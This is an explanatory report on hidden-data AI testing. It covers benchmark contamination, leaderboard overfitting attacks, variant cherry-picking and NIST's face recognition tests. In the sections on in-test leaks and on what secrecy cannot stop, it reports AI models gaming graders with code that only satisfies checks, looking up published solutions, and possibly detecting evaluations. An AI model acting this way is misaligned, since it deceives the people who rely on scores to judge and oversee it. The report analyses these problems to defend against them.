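# Government-hosted AI testing on hidden data: contamination, gaming and independence

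## What a hidden-data testing platform is and what it must withstand

A hidden-data testing platform measures AI systems on questions, images or recordings that the systems' developers have not seen. The body that runs the platform, the test host, keeps the data, runs the systems and publishes the scores. Companies, university groups and some public bodies host such tests. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the US Department of Commerce, was already testing face recognition software on secret data in 2006. In July 2026 it published the road map for a broader service, the AI Technology Evaluation. NIST (2026) says the agency can act as a neutral third party and can test on unreleased data. Using unreleased data keeps the test out of training sets and suits owners who do not want their data made public. The service started with three tests and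 the results of one model.

Developers make a modern AI system by adjusting it until it fits a large collection of examples, the training data. To find out whether the system has learned anything that carries over to new cases, somebody has to try it on other examples, the test data. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) adds the condition that a research community has adopted it as a common framework. Test data are held-out, or hidden, if the host keeps them from developers so that no system can have trained on them. Sequestered data are held-out data that stay on the host's own machines before, during and after the test. A host can hold data out without sequestering them, for instance by keeping them secret until the day of the test and then sending them to every participant, but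 this works only once for any given set of data.

### Contamination and its effect on scores

Contamination means that test items, or close copies of them, have entered a system's training data. It can happen without bad intent, because language models, which read and write text, train on a large part of the public web, and many benchmarks came from the web. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) points out that the MATH benchmark consists of problems from American mathematics contests that were already online.

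In *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for traces of such leaks in 31 models, using MATH and a set of school arithmetic problems called GSM8K. Both have a training split, which developers may train on, and a test split, which they should not. In one check, the team cut each item off at five random points and let the model continue. A model that produces the next five tokens (words or pieces of words) exactly at all five points has very probably trained on the text. Qwen-1.8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, did this for 223 training items of GSM8K, 67 training items of MATH and 25 test items of MATH. About half of the 31 models may have trained on the training splits, which breaks no rule but makes comparisons unfair if developers don't disclose it.

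Exact matching is easy to evade, even by accident. Aquila2-34B was trained by mistake on the whole GSM8K test split, and the check did not detect this, apparently because the leaked copies were formatted differently. Xu and colleagues also distinguish an input leak, where only the question leaks, from an input-output leak, where the answer leaks too.

*Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a leak raises scores by deliberately leaking a test into training data. The team trained dozens of small language models from scratch, with 34 million to 344 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They mixed between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which contains 5,000 problems with their solutions, into the training text, keeping the total amount of text the same for each model size. Models trained on ten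 copies or fewer scored close to the uncontaminated ones, but at around 100 copies scores jumped to roughly the maximum. When the team reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, scores fell back to practically zero because the models had learned the text of the solutions but no mathematics.

The same experiment tracked a finer quantity, the loss, which measures how improbable a model finds the correct solutions (lower is better). For each number of copies R, the team fitted a curve of the form

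L(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R) · C^(−α(R))

where C is the computing work spent on training and E(R) is the floor that the loss approaches as C grows without limit. C₀ and α are constants of the fit. The floor stood at 3.594 with no copies and at 0.0347 with 316. A single copy was enough to take almost all the models below the clean floor. If the curve holds at larger scales, then, no amount of computing on clean text would buy what one leaked copy buys. That is a statement about loss, however, and the models with a single copy still solved hardly any problems.

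The amount of contamination that did the damage was also large. The MATH test set runs to about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies made up roughly 2% of the largest model's training text and a fifth of the smallest one's. A stray copy on a website would make up a far smaller share. But larger models gained more from the same number of copies, and Schaeffer and colleagues warn that their thresholds may shift for commercial models, which are far bigger than any they trained.

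For the big models, the evidence comes from questioning them directly. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines 500 programming tasks taken from public open-source projects. OpenAI had one of its models, GPT-5, question three others (GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) over 15 turns per task, while another model checked that GPT-5 had not given away the answer. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original human fix or details of the task text word for word. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and urged other developers to do the same. The probe shows that the models had been exposed to some of the tasks, but it does not measure how much this inflated their scores.

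Training on near-copies of test items can also raise scores. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for items that pose the same problem as a test item in different words. They found at least one for every task in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76% of the tasks in a harder programming set. The best single filter that developers use removed 6.5% of these duplicates. The researchers also trained models on artificial near-copies of items from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, at the rate they had estimated for real training data, about 4 items in 10,000. Scores rose by 10 to 11 percentage points on other MuSR items, whose near-copies the models had not been trained on.

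This seems to conflict with the results of Schaeffer and colleagues, whose models failed even when a problem was only reworded. The models in the MuSR experiment were much larger and had already been through ordinary training before they were trained on the copies, so both results may well be right for their own setting. The MuSR result is more worrying for a test host, because publishing half of a benchmark as a sample may raise scores on the hidden half by several points.

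Contamination can inflate scores without changing rankings much. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared the ranking of 47 public models on four benchmarks with their ranking on paraphrased versions of the same items. The two rankings correlated at 0.997, and no model moved more than three places, though the models are rather old (Llama 2 and its contemporaries). If every developer scrapes the same web, their scores rise together. But when Xiao and Cheng added a model that researchers had deliberately contaminated, it dropped 17 places on GSM8K once the items were paraphrased. Hidden data therefore matter most to buyers who need to know a product's actual error rate and to anyone who suspects that one competitor has trained on the test.

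A leak can also happen during the test. The US testing centre, NIST's AI evaluation unit, found in its logs that models with internet access had looked up published solutions to computer security puzzles. It calls this solution contamination and distinguishes it from grader gaming, where a model exploits a flaw in the automatic scoring, for example by adding code that does nothing except satisfy the checks. Gaming in general means raising a score without raising the ability it is meant to measure. Hidden data help against solution contamination, since nobody has posted the answers online, but do little against grader gaming.

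### Three ways to bring model and data together

The oldest arrangement is to send developers the test data without the answers. They run their own systems and return the outputs for the host to score. The host never handles the software, so trade secrets are safe. But this design gives developers the questions (Xu and colleagues' input leak), and only the rules stop them from working out the answers by hand or keeping the items for later training.

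In a model-to-data arrangement the software travels instead. Developers submit a working program, the host runs it on its own machines, and the developers get back only results. NIST tests face recognition in this way, and it often keeps the data secret even after a test has ended. This is the only one of the three arrangements under which data can stay sequestered in the full sense. It asks more of everybody: the host needs computers that can run the system, and the developer has to trust the host with a product that may have cost a fortune to build. (A secure enclave, a processor that keeps its contents encrypted and proves which software it is running, might reduce the trust required.)

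Most commercial language models never leave their owners' servers, so testers have to send questions and receive replies through an interface called an API. NIST's programme for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) works this way, and the glossary of NIST (2025) defines an application as a generative AI system to which the agency has API access for testing. The host keeps the correct answers to itself, but the owner's servers receive every question in full. Truong, Wang and colleagues warn in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that a provider may log those questions and train on them, as Xu and colleagues had warned earlier. After one round of testing, the host is therefore relying on the provider's promise not to do so.

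The platform also cannot easily check which model is answering. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts that Meta entered LM Arena, a website where users vote between anonymous answers, with a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that differed substantially from the public version.

### What to hide and what to publish

Truong and colleagues divide a benchmark into content and design. The content is the questions, the answer key, the rule for matching replies to the key and the formula for combining individual results into a total. The design is the ability the benchmark claims to measure and the evidence that the score measures it. They want the content private and the design public. Their model is the SAT, the American college admission test, whose owner keeps the current questions secret but publishes specifications and studies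 of how well scores predict college grades.

Part of their argument comes from economic theory, which treats the benchmark's maker as moving first and the developer as responding. If the developer knows exactly what the test rewards, it can spend its effort on that alone. In one model they review, the evaluator announces that it will choose at random between two ways of weighting its measures, which forces the party being evaluated to spread its effort across several of them. They concede that such results depend on the assumptions, and that openness can work better where the party being evaluated responds by truly improving.

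It is unclear which of the two parts scoring belongs to. Truong and colleagues count the scoring rule as content when they define their terms, but elsewhere they list scoring criteria and methods among the things to disclose. NIST publishes its metrics and hides only the data, which suggests that scoring belongs in the public design. Good public design is hard to find. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 call for comments, describes consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

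Those who want everything open, including the questions, argue that outsiders cannot catch a test's mistakes unless they can rerun it. Benchmarks contain many mistakes. Schaeffer and colleagues ran MATH's official solutions through a widely used scoring program, which gave the solutions a score of about 70% because of a bug. They could find the bug because both the solutions and the code were public. OpenAI reviewed 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its models often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, the replacement it had recommended, were also broken. A secret benchmark could be just as flawed, and only its owner would be able to notice.

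*IBIB* (2026), a testing protocol written entirely by employees of Iterate.ai, a software company that sells AI, relies on private documents and acknowledges that such a collection is "unfalsifiable by the reader". Advocates of full openness would fight contamination by constantly adding new questions. Wohnig and colleagues propose a compromise in which each question stays secret until it has been used, and is then retired and released for inspection. That answers much of the reproducibility objection, but somebody has to pay for a permanent supply of new questions.

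### Why a public host, and at what price

When test data is secret, outsiders have to trust whoever holds it. Bansal and Maini are concerned about companies that sell training data to AI developers and also rank those developers' models on private tests. Their main example is Scale AI, which evaluates models from OpenAI and Cohere and has had both as customers. Such a firm has a motive to write tests that favour its clients. It might also favour them without meaning to, if the same experts write the training examples and judge the answers.

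Bansal and Maini simulated how this can happen without any intent to cheat. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet played the experts of two rival companies, and each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions. The researchers trained one copy of a third model, Mistral, on each set of answers, and GPT-4o and Claude then each compared the two copies on 805 new queries. Claude preferred the copy trained on its own answers in 60.9% of cases, and GPT-4o preferred its own in 50.7%. On the Elo scale used in chess, the copy trained on Claude's answers led by 81 points when Claude judged, while the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers led by 7 points when GPT-4o judged.

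The paper reports a "self-bias" of 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude, but both figures come from the same difference of 93 verdicts between the judges. The experiment shows that the choice of judge can reverse a ranking, but not which judge was at fault. It also used AI models in place of human experts, and Bansal and Maini say they see no such effect in Scale AI's actual rankings.

FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems hidden from the public, is a case of mixed interests. OpenAI paid for its development and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems did not know this, and it was disclosed only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's performance.

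A public measurement agency has no training data to sell and no clients among the contestants. NIST (2024) describes itself as a neutral party that does not choose which systems to test and tests nothing that the owner has not submitted. (That opens the door to participation bias, because a developer who expects a bad result can stay away.)

A public host has its own dependencies. ARIA partly fulfilled a task that President Biden set in an executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The programme was still publishing in November 2025, but a new president could change or end a test that began on a predecessor's instruction. Congress funds NIST year by year, and civil-service rules slow the hiring of engineers, whom AI companies pay far more. Under the road map for the AI Technology Evaluation, the scope and timing of every phase depend on capacity and on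 how many outsiders take part. A public host can still be captured, meaning that it comes to serve the firms it tests, or another interested party, instead of the public.

Any such platform raises four questions. Can the data leak, whether through a published sample, an API log or a participant who keeps a copy? Can a developer game the score without a leak, for instance by submitting repeatedly and learning from the results? Can a company, a minister, a funder or anyone else distort the test or stop it? And how long has the platform lasted? Survival alone is weak evidence of independence, since a test that offends nobody may last a long time, but a platform that closes after two rounds cannot show whether the technology is improving.

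## How developers can gain on a test they cannot see

Even if a test host keeps the only copy of its data perfectly safe on its own machines, developers can learn about the data from the scores the host has to publish. The host computes each score from the hidden answers, so each score reveals a little about them, and a developer who may submit repeatedly can use the scores to fit a system to the hidden items. This is adaptive overfitting ("adaptive" because each submission can build on the results of earlier ones). Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) points out that the empirical sciences have the same problem, because researchers often choose their next analysis after seeing the results of the last one.

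### Scoring 60% with coin tosses

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that takes no skill at the task. Imagine a test of n yes/no items. The developer fills in k answer sheets by tossing a coin, submits them all and notes the scores. By luck, some sheets score a little above half and others a little below. The developer reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below half, which lifts each one above half by the same distance. The developer then makes a final sheet, giving each item the answer that most of the k sheets now give.

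Keeping the test items hidden does not prevent this. The developer then has to submit programs instead of answer sheets, but a program can compute an answer from any file it receives that looks random but is always the same for that file.

The size of the gain follows from the ordinary statistics of coin tosses. A random sheet's score has a mean of 1/2 and a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), and on average it lands about 0.8 standard deviations from the mean, on one side or the other. After the reversals, each sheet is therefore right about any given item with probability 1/2 + 0.4/√n. On that item the k sheets cast k votes. The number of correct votes exceeds k/2 by 0.4k/√n on average, and varies around that average with a standard deviation of √k/2. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives 0.8√(k/n), so the final sheet has an expected accuracy of about

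Φ(0.8√(k/n))

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve lying below the point x standard deviations above its mean.

With 3,000 items and 300 submissions, each sheet is right 50.7% of the time after the reversals. On a typical item about 152 of the 300 votes are correct, against 150 for pure chance. That small surplus, repeated over the whole test, is enough: 0.8√(300/3,000) is 0.25, and Φ(0.25) is 60%. The final sheet gets about 1,800 items right instead of 1,500, and on new items it would fall straight back to 50%. (Blum and Hardt prove only that the gain is of the order of √(k/n). Their version discards the sheets below half instead of reversing them, which wastes half the submissions and gives about 57% here.)

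A real developer would start from something better than random guesses. Suppose it has two systems, each 90% accurate, which disagree on 300 of the 3,000 items. In each submission, a random rule picks which system answers each item. The attack now works only on the 300 disputed items, but it works much better there because 300 submissions is a large number for so few items. The formula gives 79% accuracy on them, or 236 correct answers instead of 150. This raises the combined score from 90% to almost 93%, which would look like an ordinary engineering advance.

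Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, prove that when each question has m possible answers instead of two, the most that any attack can gain shrinks roughly with the square root of m, as long as submissions are few. A more detailed score, however, helps the attacker. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) describes an attack on a cervical cancer screening contest hosted by Kaggle, a machine-learning competition website. The contest's score depended on the confidence an entry assigned to each answer. Using only the returned scores, the attack reached a perfect result and fourth place among 848 entrants. This was only the first stage of the contest, which served mostly to show contestants how they were doing.

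### What the host can do

The simplest defence is to limit submissions. NIST's four-month rule for face recognition allows three a year, and at that rate a developer would need a century to make 300. In five years it could make 15, which would raise the coin-tosser's score to about 52% and add 0.7 points to the score of the developer with two good systems. That seems tolerable, though honest developers would have to wait months to learn whether a change has helped. The limit also has to apply to the whole company, or a firm could double its submissions by entering through two subsidiaries.

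Rounding the scores stops the attack only if the rounding is coarse. Blum and Hardt show that the attack survives errors of about 1/√n in each reported score, which is 1.8 percentage points on 3,000 items. Kaggle was rounding to five decimal places at the time, which was far too fine to stop it. A host that rounded coarsely enough to do so could no longer tell the leading entrants apart.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, restricts when the host reports a new score. The host sets a margin, say one point. If a submission beats the developer's previous best by more than the margin, the host reports the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best. A developer at 90% whose next system scores 90.7%, or 60%, sees "90%" in both cases. Most sheets of coin-toss answers therefore reveal almost nothing, and each new record makes the next one less likely. The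 Ladder's guaranteed limit on error grows with the cube root of log k, where k is the number of submissions, while the error of ordinary score reporting can grow with the square root of k. Going from 300 submissions to 30,000 multiplies √k by ten but raises the cube root of log k by about a fifth.

Choosing the margin in advance is awkward, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that computes it. The host compares the new submission with the previous best item by item, then divides the standard deviation of the differences by the square root of the number of items. When they attacked this version on 4,000 simulated items, with the attack adapted to the Ladder, the reported score stayed within the error that luck alone would produce. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest about photo quality, the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's ordinary method. The rule therefore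 did little harm there, although the contest had little overfitting to begin with.

The guarantee is weaker when the test is small or an entrant uses several accounts. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports severe overfitting of a Ladder leaderboard when the test set is small. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant holds. Developers also learn nothing from a submission that falls short, not even whether it was worse than the last one.

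The reusable holdout, from *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), answers a wider range of questions. The analyst has a training set and may query the hidden set only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. For each query, the algorithm compares the averages on the two sets. If they roughly agree, it returns the training figure, which the analyst already had. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the hidden figure with random noise added, and the number of such answers is limited. The analyst therefore gains information about the hidden data only when they have overfitted the training set. This method suits a scientist exploring one dataset better than a public test host, because the comparison needs training data from the same source as the test, and developers of commercial systems train on their own data.

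Fresh data are the most reliable protection against adaptive overfitting, because developers cannot use past scores to learn about answers that did not count towards them. Kaggle applies this idea at little expense by splitting each test set in two. Contestants see their scores on the public part during the contest, and their scores on the private part decide the winner. A standing public test has no end date, so its host would need new items for every final ranking. The host could also add the randomness that Truong and colleagues favour by drawing a different sample from a large hidden pool for each submission, but this would give buyers noisier rankings.

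### How much overfitting happens in practice

All these attacks assume someone who is trying to cheat. Kaggle's divided test sets also allow a check on ordinary contestants, because a system that has overfitted the public part should do worse on the private part. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared results on the two parts for 120 competitions and found little sign of overfitting. One speech recognition contest drew 24,263 submissions against only 3,171 public items, yet accuracy among the top tenth of entries was if anything slightly higher on the private part. In a contest about insurance purchases, the top entries did about one point worse on the private part. The large gaps came from contests with very small test sets (one had 90 public items) or with public and private parts that differed in kind. Roelofs and colleagues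 suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum for a test set, but caution that a reliable recommendation needs more research.

Researchers had been tuning systems for almost ten years to the same test images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs that programs have to label. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) gathered 10,000 new images, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new images, and the best model dropped from 83% to 72%. Recht and colleagues attribute the drop to the new images, which seem to have been slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidates, accuracy returned almost exactly to its old level. If overfitting had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, because they had had the most chances to adapt to the old images,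 but they lost slightly less. Each point of progress on the old images corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ones, and the order of the models barely changed.

The ImageNet result suggests that rankings are more reliable than scores. A buyer who took "83%" as the accuracy to expect on similar photographs would have been wrong by 11 points, even though nobody had gamed the test. A hidden test has the same weakness if its items differ slightly from the cases the buyer will meet.

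In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured the gain from tuning directly on the test. They trained 36,000 small models on five benchmarks and chose the hyperparameters (settings such as the speed of learning) in two ways: by test scores, and in the proper way, by scores on separate validation data. With 30 settings to choose from, tuning on the test did raise scores, but in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark in the main results, the average gain was smaller than the normal variation between training runs. On the two image benchmarks, both methods picked the same settings in over 40% of runs. Rankings stayed almost the same when every model was tuned on the test, but a developer who does this while its rivals don't still gets an unfair advantage.

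Blum and Hardt suggest that ordinary developers overfit so little because they pay attention only to clear improvements over their previous best, in effect running the Ladder on themselves. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, show that this explanation can fail when a benchmark reports a score for each of several tasks, as benchmarks for language models usually do. A submission that sets no overall record may still be the best at, say, arithmetic and translation combined, so the developer learns something new from many more submissions. In their theory, if the number of tasks is fixed, the test set needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. Once the number of tasks reaches a modest multiple of that logarithm, the test set has to grow with the square root of the number of submissions, and the Ladder loses its advantage.

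They tried this on the archived results of four language-model benchmarks, using the attack with two systems and a random rule for choosing between them. Each attack used 2,048 or 32,768 submissions. They counted a false winner whenever the final combination came first on the reused items but not on items held back from the attack. When the attacker saw only new records in the overall score, a false winner emerged in 49% of trials, averaged over the benchmarks. The rate was 95% when the attacker saw the task-by-task scores of every submission that no earlier submission had matched or beaten on every task. On HELM Lite, one of the four benchmarks, the rate rose from under 1% to 99%. The final combination never came first on the held-back items.

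Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into this problem. No public host will accept 2,048 submissions from one company, so a strict limit on submissions still protects it. But the reassuring studies mostly concern single scores and entrants who were not attacking the test, and a company with billions at stake may behave differently from a Kaggle hobbyist. Separate results for each type of photograph or question give buyers what they need, but a host that publishes them should allow fewer submissions in exchange.

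### Entering many variants and keeping the best

A developer can also gain without learning anything from earlier scores, by entering many versions of a system at once and publishing only the highest score. Fresh questions don't prevent this, because each version's score still depends partly on luck.

The LM Arena website, then called Chatbot Arena, let some companies test private variants of their models without publishing all the scores, and it had not announced that they could. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of two million votes on anonymous answers and sampled the site's traffic from January to March 2025. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to the release of Llama 4, and 16 more on the site's separate image ranking. Google had 10. The academic laboratories had none, perhaps because nobody had told them they could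 test this way.

To test how much this helps, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model without telling the site. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other companies' models or versions ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so the difference is well within chance, but a developer who can keep the higher-scoring copy gains those points without improving the model. Two real variants of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The team's simulation is harder to use because the paper puts the gain at about 50 points for 20 variants in one passage and about 100 points for 10 in another. The team could not see the scores of Meta's variants, so how much Meta gained is unknown. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the same site.

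On a test with right and wrong answers, we can calculate how much a developer gains by entering many variants of a system. A system that is 90% accurate, tested on 3,000 items, has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/3,000), or 0.55 percentage points. This is the typical distance between its score and its true accuracy. Suppose a developer enters 27 equally good variants whose errors are independent. The highest of 27 independent draws from a bell curve is, on average, 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the best variant will score about 1.1 points too high on average. On a test of 641 items, the standard error is 1.18 points and the gain is about 2.4 points.

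Real variants gain less, because versions of one model tend to get the same items wrong. If the errors of any two variants have correlation ρ, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.8 reduces the 1.1-point gain to about half a point. When the variants differ in true quality, part of the winner's lead is real, and a developer ought to choose the better product. The part due to luck disappears if the host retests the winner on new items.

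Singh and colleagues recommend that the site publish every score, without letting developers withdraw any, and limit how many variants a developer may test at once, for instance to three. Under the same assumptions as before, the best of three gains just under half a point on 3,000 items, so the cap alone removes more than half of the advantage. Publishing every score lets readers see the rest, since a top score is much less impressive when 26 near-identical variants from the same developer scored lower.

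### What secrecy cannot stop

Developers can train a model for the kind of task a test uses even when the items are hidden. Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of questions in the style of the Arena. The model won 23.5% of its comparisons with no Arena data in the mixture and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of it, but it improved little on other tasks of interest. It had become better at answering the kinds of questions Arena users ask and at giving the kinds of answers they like. A developer who reads a public test's specifications can do the same by producing thousands of practice items that match them.

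If such tuning also improves a model's performance on real cases, the test has directed effort usefully, but if it doesn't, the tuning is gaming. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes evidence that the gains often don't carry over, and that models that do well on familiar benchmark tasks lose much of their performance when the requirements or the starting code change slightly. A host can likewise vary the form of its tasks as well as their content. This is in tension with the case for a public design, because developers can rehearse for a test more easily when the host describes its form precisely.

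AI models also break test rules themselves. The UK AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that every model it had tested for this behaviour tried to cheat, according to CyberScoop's *AI models keep getting caught cheating*.

A product can also detect when it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this for years. Regulators measured exhaust fumes in a laboratory, running the car on rollers through a published schedule of speeds. Software in the cars monitored signals such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. When these matched the laboratory test, the software turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, as the US Environmental Protection Agency announced in September 2015. Keeping the schedule secret would not have helped much, because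 the software could still have detected the test from a steering wheel that stayed still for twenty minutes while the car was driving.

An AI product may also be able to detect that it is being tested. A program on a host's machine may recognise the format of the files or the absence of an internet connection. A company that serves its model through an API can detect a test more easily, because it can see which account sends the questions, and it could route them to a better model than its customers get. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap in Volkswagen's figures by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. The nearest equivalent for a test host is to buy the product under an ordinary customer's name, run some of the hidden items on it and compare the results with the official score, although this reveals those items to the company.

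## Face recognition testing at NIST

NIST has compared face recognition systems since 2000, and since 2017 it has accepted new ones year-round. The programme grew out of FERET (Face Recognition Technology), a US government project of the 1990s. FERET paid researchers to develop algorithms for police, security and intelligence staff, and collected a database of faces to measure progress.

According to NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, the first vendor test, in 2000, compared products on one standard set of images and separately tested them for access control. Five companies took part, according to *Who Has the Best Face Recognition?* In 2002 NIST required the systems to work without human help. In 2006 it supplied the secret images and the computing environment, and NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) 2006* lists algorithms from 22 organisations in ten countries. One purpose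 of that round was to check independently whether a separate government project had met its goal of cutting errors tenfold from 2002 levels.

These rounds were slow: the 2013 test ran for 18 months, and a company that missed it had to wait years for another chance. In February 2017 NIST opened a test of verification, which compares two photographs, and set no closing date. A year later it reopened its test of searches through large collections. In 2023 it split the programme in two, as reported in Biometric Update's *NIST splits FRVT into face biometrics and facial analysis evaluations*. The Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) covers software that establishes who somebody is. The Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) covers software that examines an image for other purposes, such as estimating age, judging picture quality or detecting a portrait blended from two people's faces.

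### One submission, step by step

To enter the search test, a developer must first sign NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2021) on paper, attach business cards and agree that NIST will publish all results under the developer's name. The developer can withdraw without any public record only until NIST receives the software.

The developer then fits its software to NIST's published interface, so that one test program can run every entry. It compiles the software and trained model into a library, a file that computers can run but people cannot easily read. NIST provides no training images and does not let the software adapt to the test images. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions*, explain that customers also almost always use such products as delivered. The developer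 runs the library on a few sample images, then encrypts the package and gives NIST a download link.

NIST reruns the samples to confirm that the software produces the same output on NIST's machines. It then measures speed, runs the full test and publishes a report, usually within a few weeks. It returns software that crashes or takes too long. The software may use only the computer's main memory, and if it tries to contact a server, NIST stops all tests for the organisation that submitted it and deletes that organisation's reports.

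The developer must wait four months before submitting to the same track again. Grother and colleagues explain that the limit is meant to slow tuning to the test data and save computing. NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), a page last updated in April 2025, still lists the rule for the main tracks. When NIST gets new test images, it normally runs only each developer's two latest entries on them.

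The images come from the everyday work of American police and immigration authorities. The search test in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021) uses six sequestered sets of images: front-view mugshots, side-view mugshots, desktop webcam pictures, portraits from immigration applications, and pictures from airport immigration lanes and from self-service kiosks for registered travellers. The main set holds 26.6 million portraits of 12.3 million people.

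Developers enter the tests for free, and the US government pays. The 2021 report acknowledges support from three parts of the Department of Homeland Security, including Customs and Border Protection, which uses face recognition at airports. Such an agency wants accurate scores because it buys the products. But it also has reason to prefer tests that resemble its own work, and the images chosen do lean towards border control.

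### What an error rate means

Face recognition software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score, and the operator sets the threshold a score must reach to count as a match. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that reach the threshold. The false non-match rate, or miss rate, is the share of comparisons between two pictures of the same person that fall below it. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate but raises the miss rate, so a miss rate means little without the false match rate at the same threshold.

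In one-to-one (1:1) verification, the software makes a single comparison, for instance between a traveller and a passport photograph. In a one-to-many (1:N) search, it compares one photograph with everyone in a gallery of N people. If the false match rate is f and the comparisons are independent, the chance that a search for somebody who is not in the gallery produces at least one false match is

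1 − (1 − f)^N

NIST reports several of its verification results at a false match rate of one in a million. In a search of a gallery of 12 million faces, that rate would yield 12 false matches on average, and almost every search would produce at least one. To limit false alarms to one search in 400, the rate has to fall to about one in 5 billion. Grother and colleagues derive that figure from 331,201 searches for people who were not in the gallery, or almost 4 trillion comparisons. They caution that this conversion from a rate per search to a rate per comparison is exact only for software that compares the photograph with every face in turn.

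At a stricter setting, which allowed one false alarm in 1,000 searches, the two most accurate systems of 2021 missed between 3% and 5% of the people who were in the gallery. If a border agency used one of these systems to check 100,000 travellers, 100 of whom were in its gallery, the system would find 95 to 97 of them and wrongly flag about 100 others. About half of its alarms would be wrong, even though it would have handled more than 99.8% of the travellers correctly.

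Police investigators usually set the threshold to zero and ask for a list of the most similar faces, so the software returns candidates even if the person they want is not in the gallery. Identification then depends on the officer who reviews the list.

### Error rates over time

Searches became much more accurate between 2013 and 2018. By the end of that period, at least 30 developers had systems that beat the best one from late 2013. After talking to the developers, NIST attributed the improvement to the adoption of deep neural networks. By 2021, the best systems failed to rank the right person first in about 0.1% of searches through 12 million good portraits. With kiosk pictures, even the more accurate systems often failed more than 20% of the time, because travellers looked down or the camera cut off part of the face.

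Verification results have changed less since then. *FRTE 1:1 Verification* (2026), a page by Neurotechnology, which takes part in the tests, summarises NIST's results for 451 developers as of 19 October 2026 and still gives the leading results from March 2023.

| Photographs compared | False match rate | Lowest miss rate, March 2023 | Lowest miss rate, October 2026 | Median miss rate, October 2026 |
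|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.21% | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Two mugshots at least 12 years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Visa portrait and border picture | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.16% | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| The same, with face angles at least 45 degrees apart | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.31% | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Two border pictures | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.32% | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border picture and kiosk picture | 1 in 100,000 | – | 3.34% | 13.17% |

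The comparison over time is rough because the border pictures used to show only adults and now include children from the age of 12. The table omits the kiosk figure for 2023 because Neurotechnology describes that test differently. The leading products seem to have little room left to improve on mugshots, but they remain far ahead of middling ones. When comparing two border pictures, the median developer's software misses a match about 17 times as often as the best.

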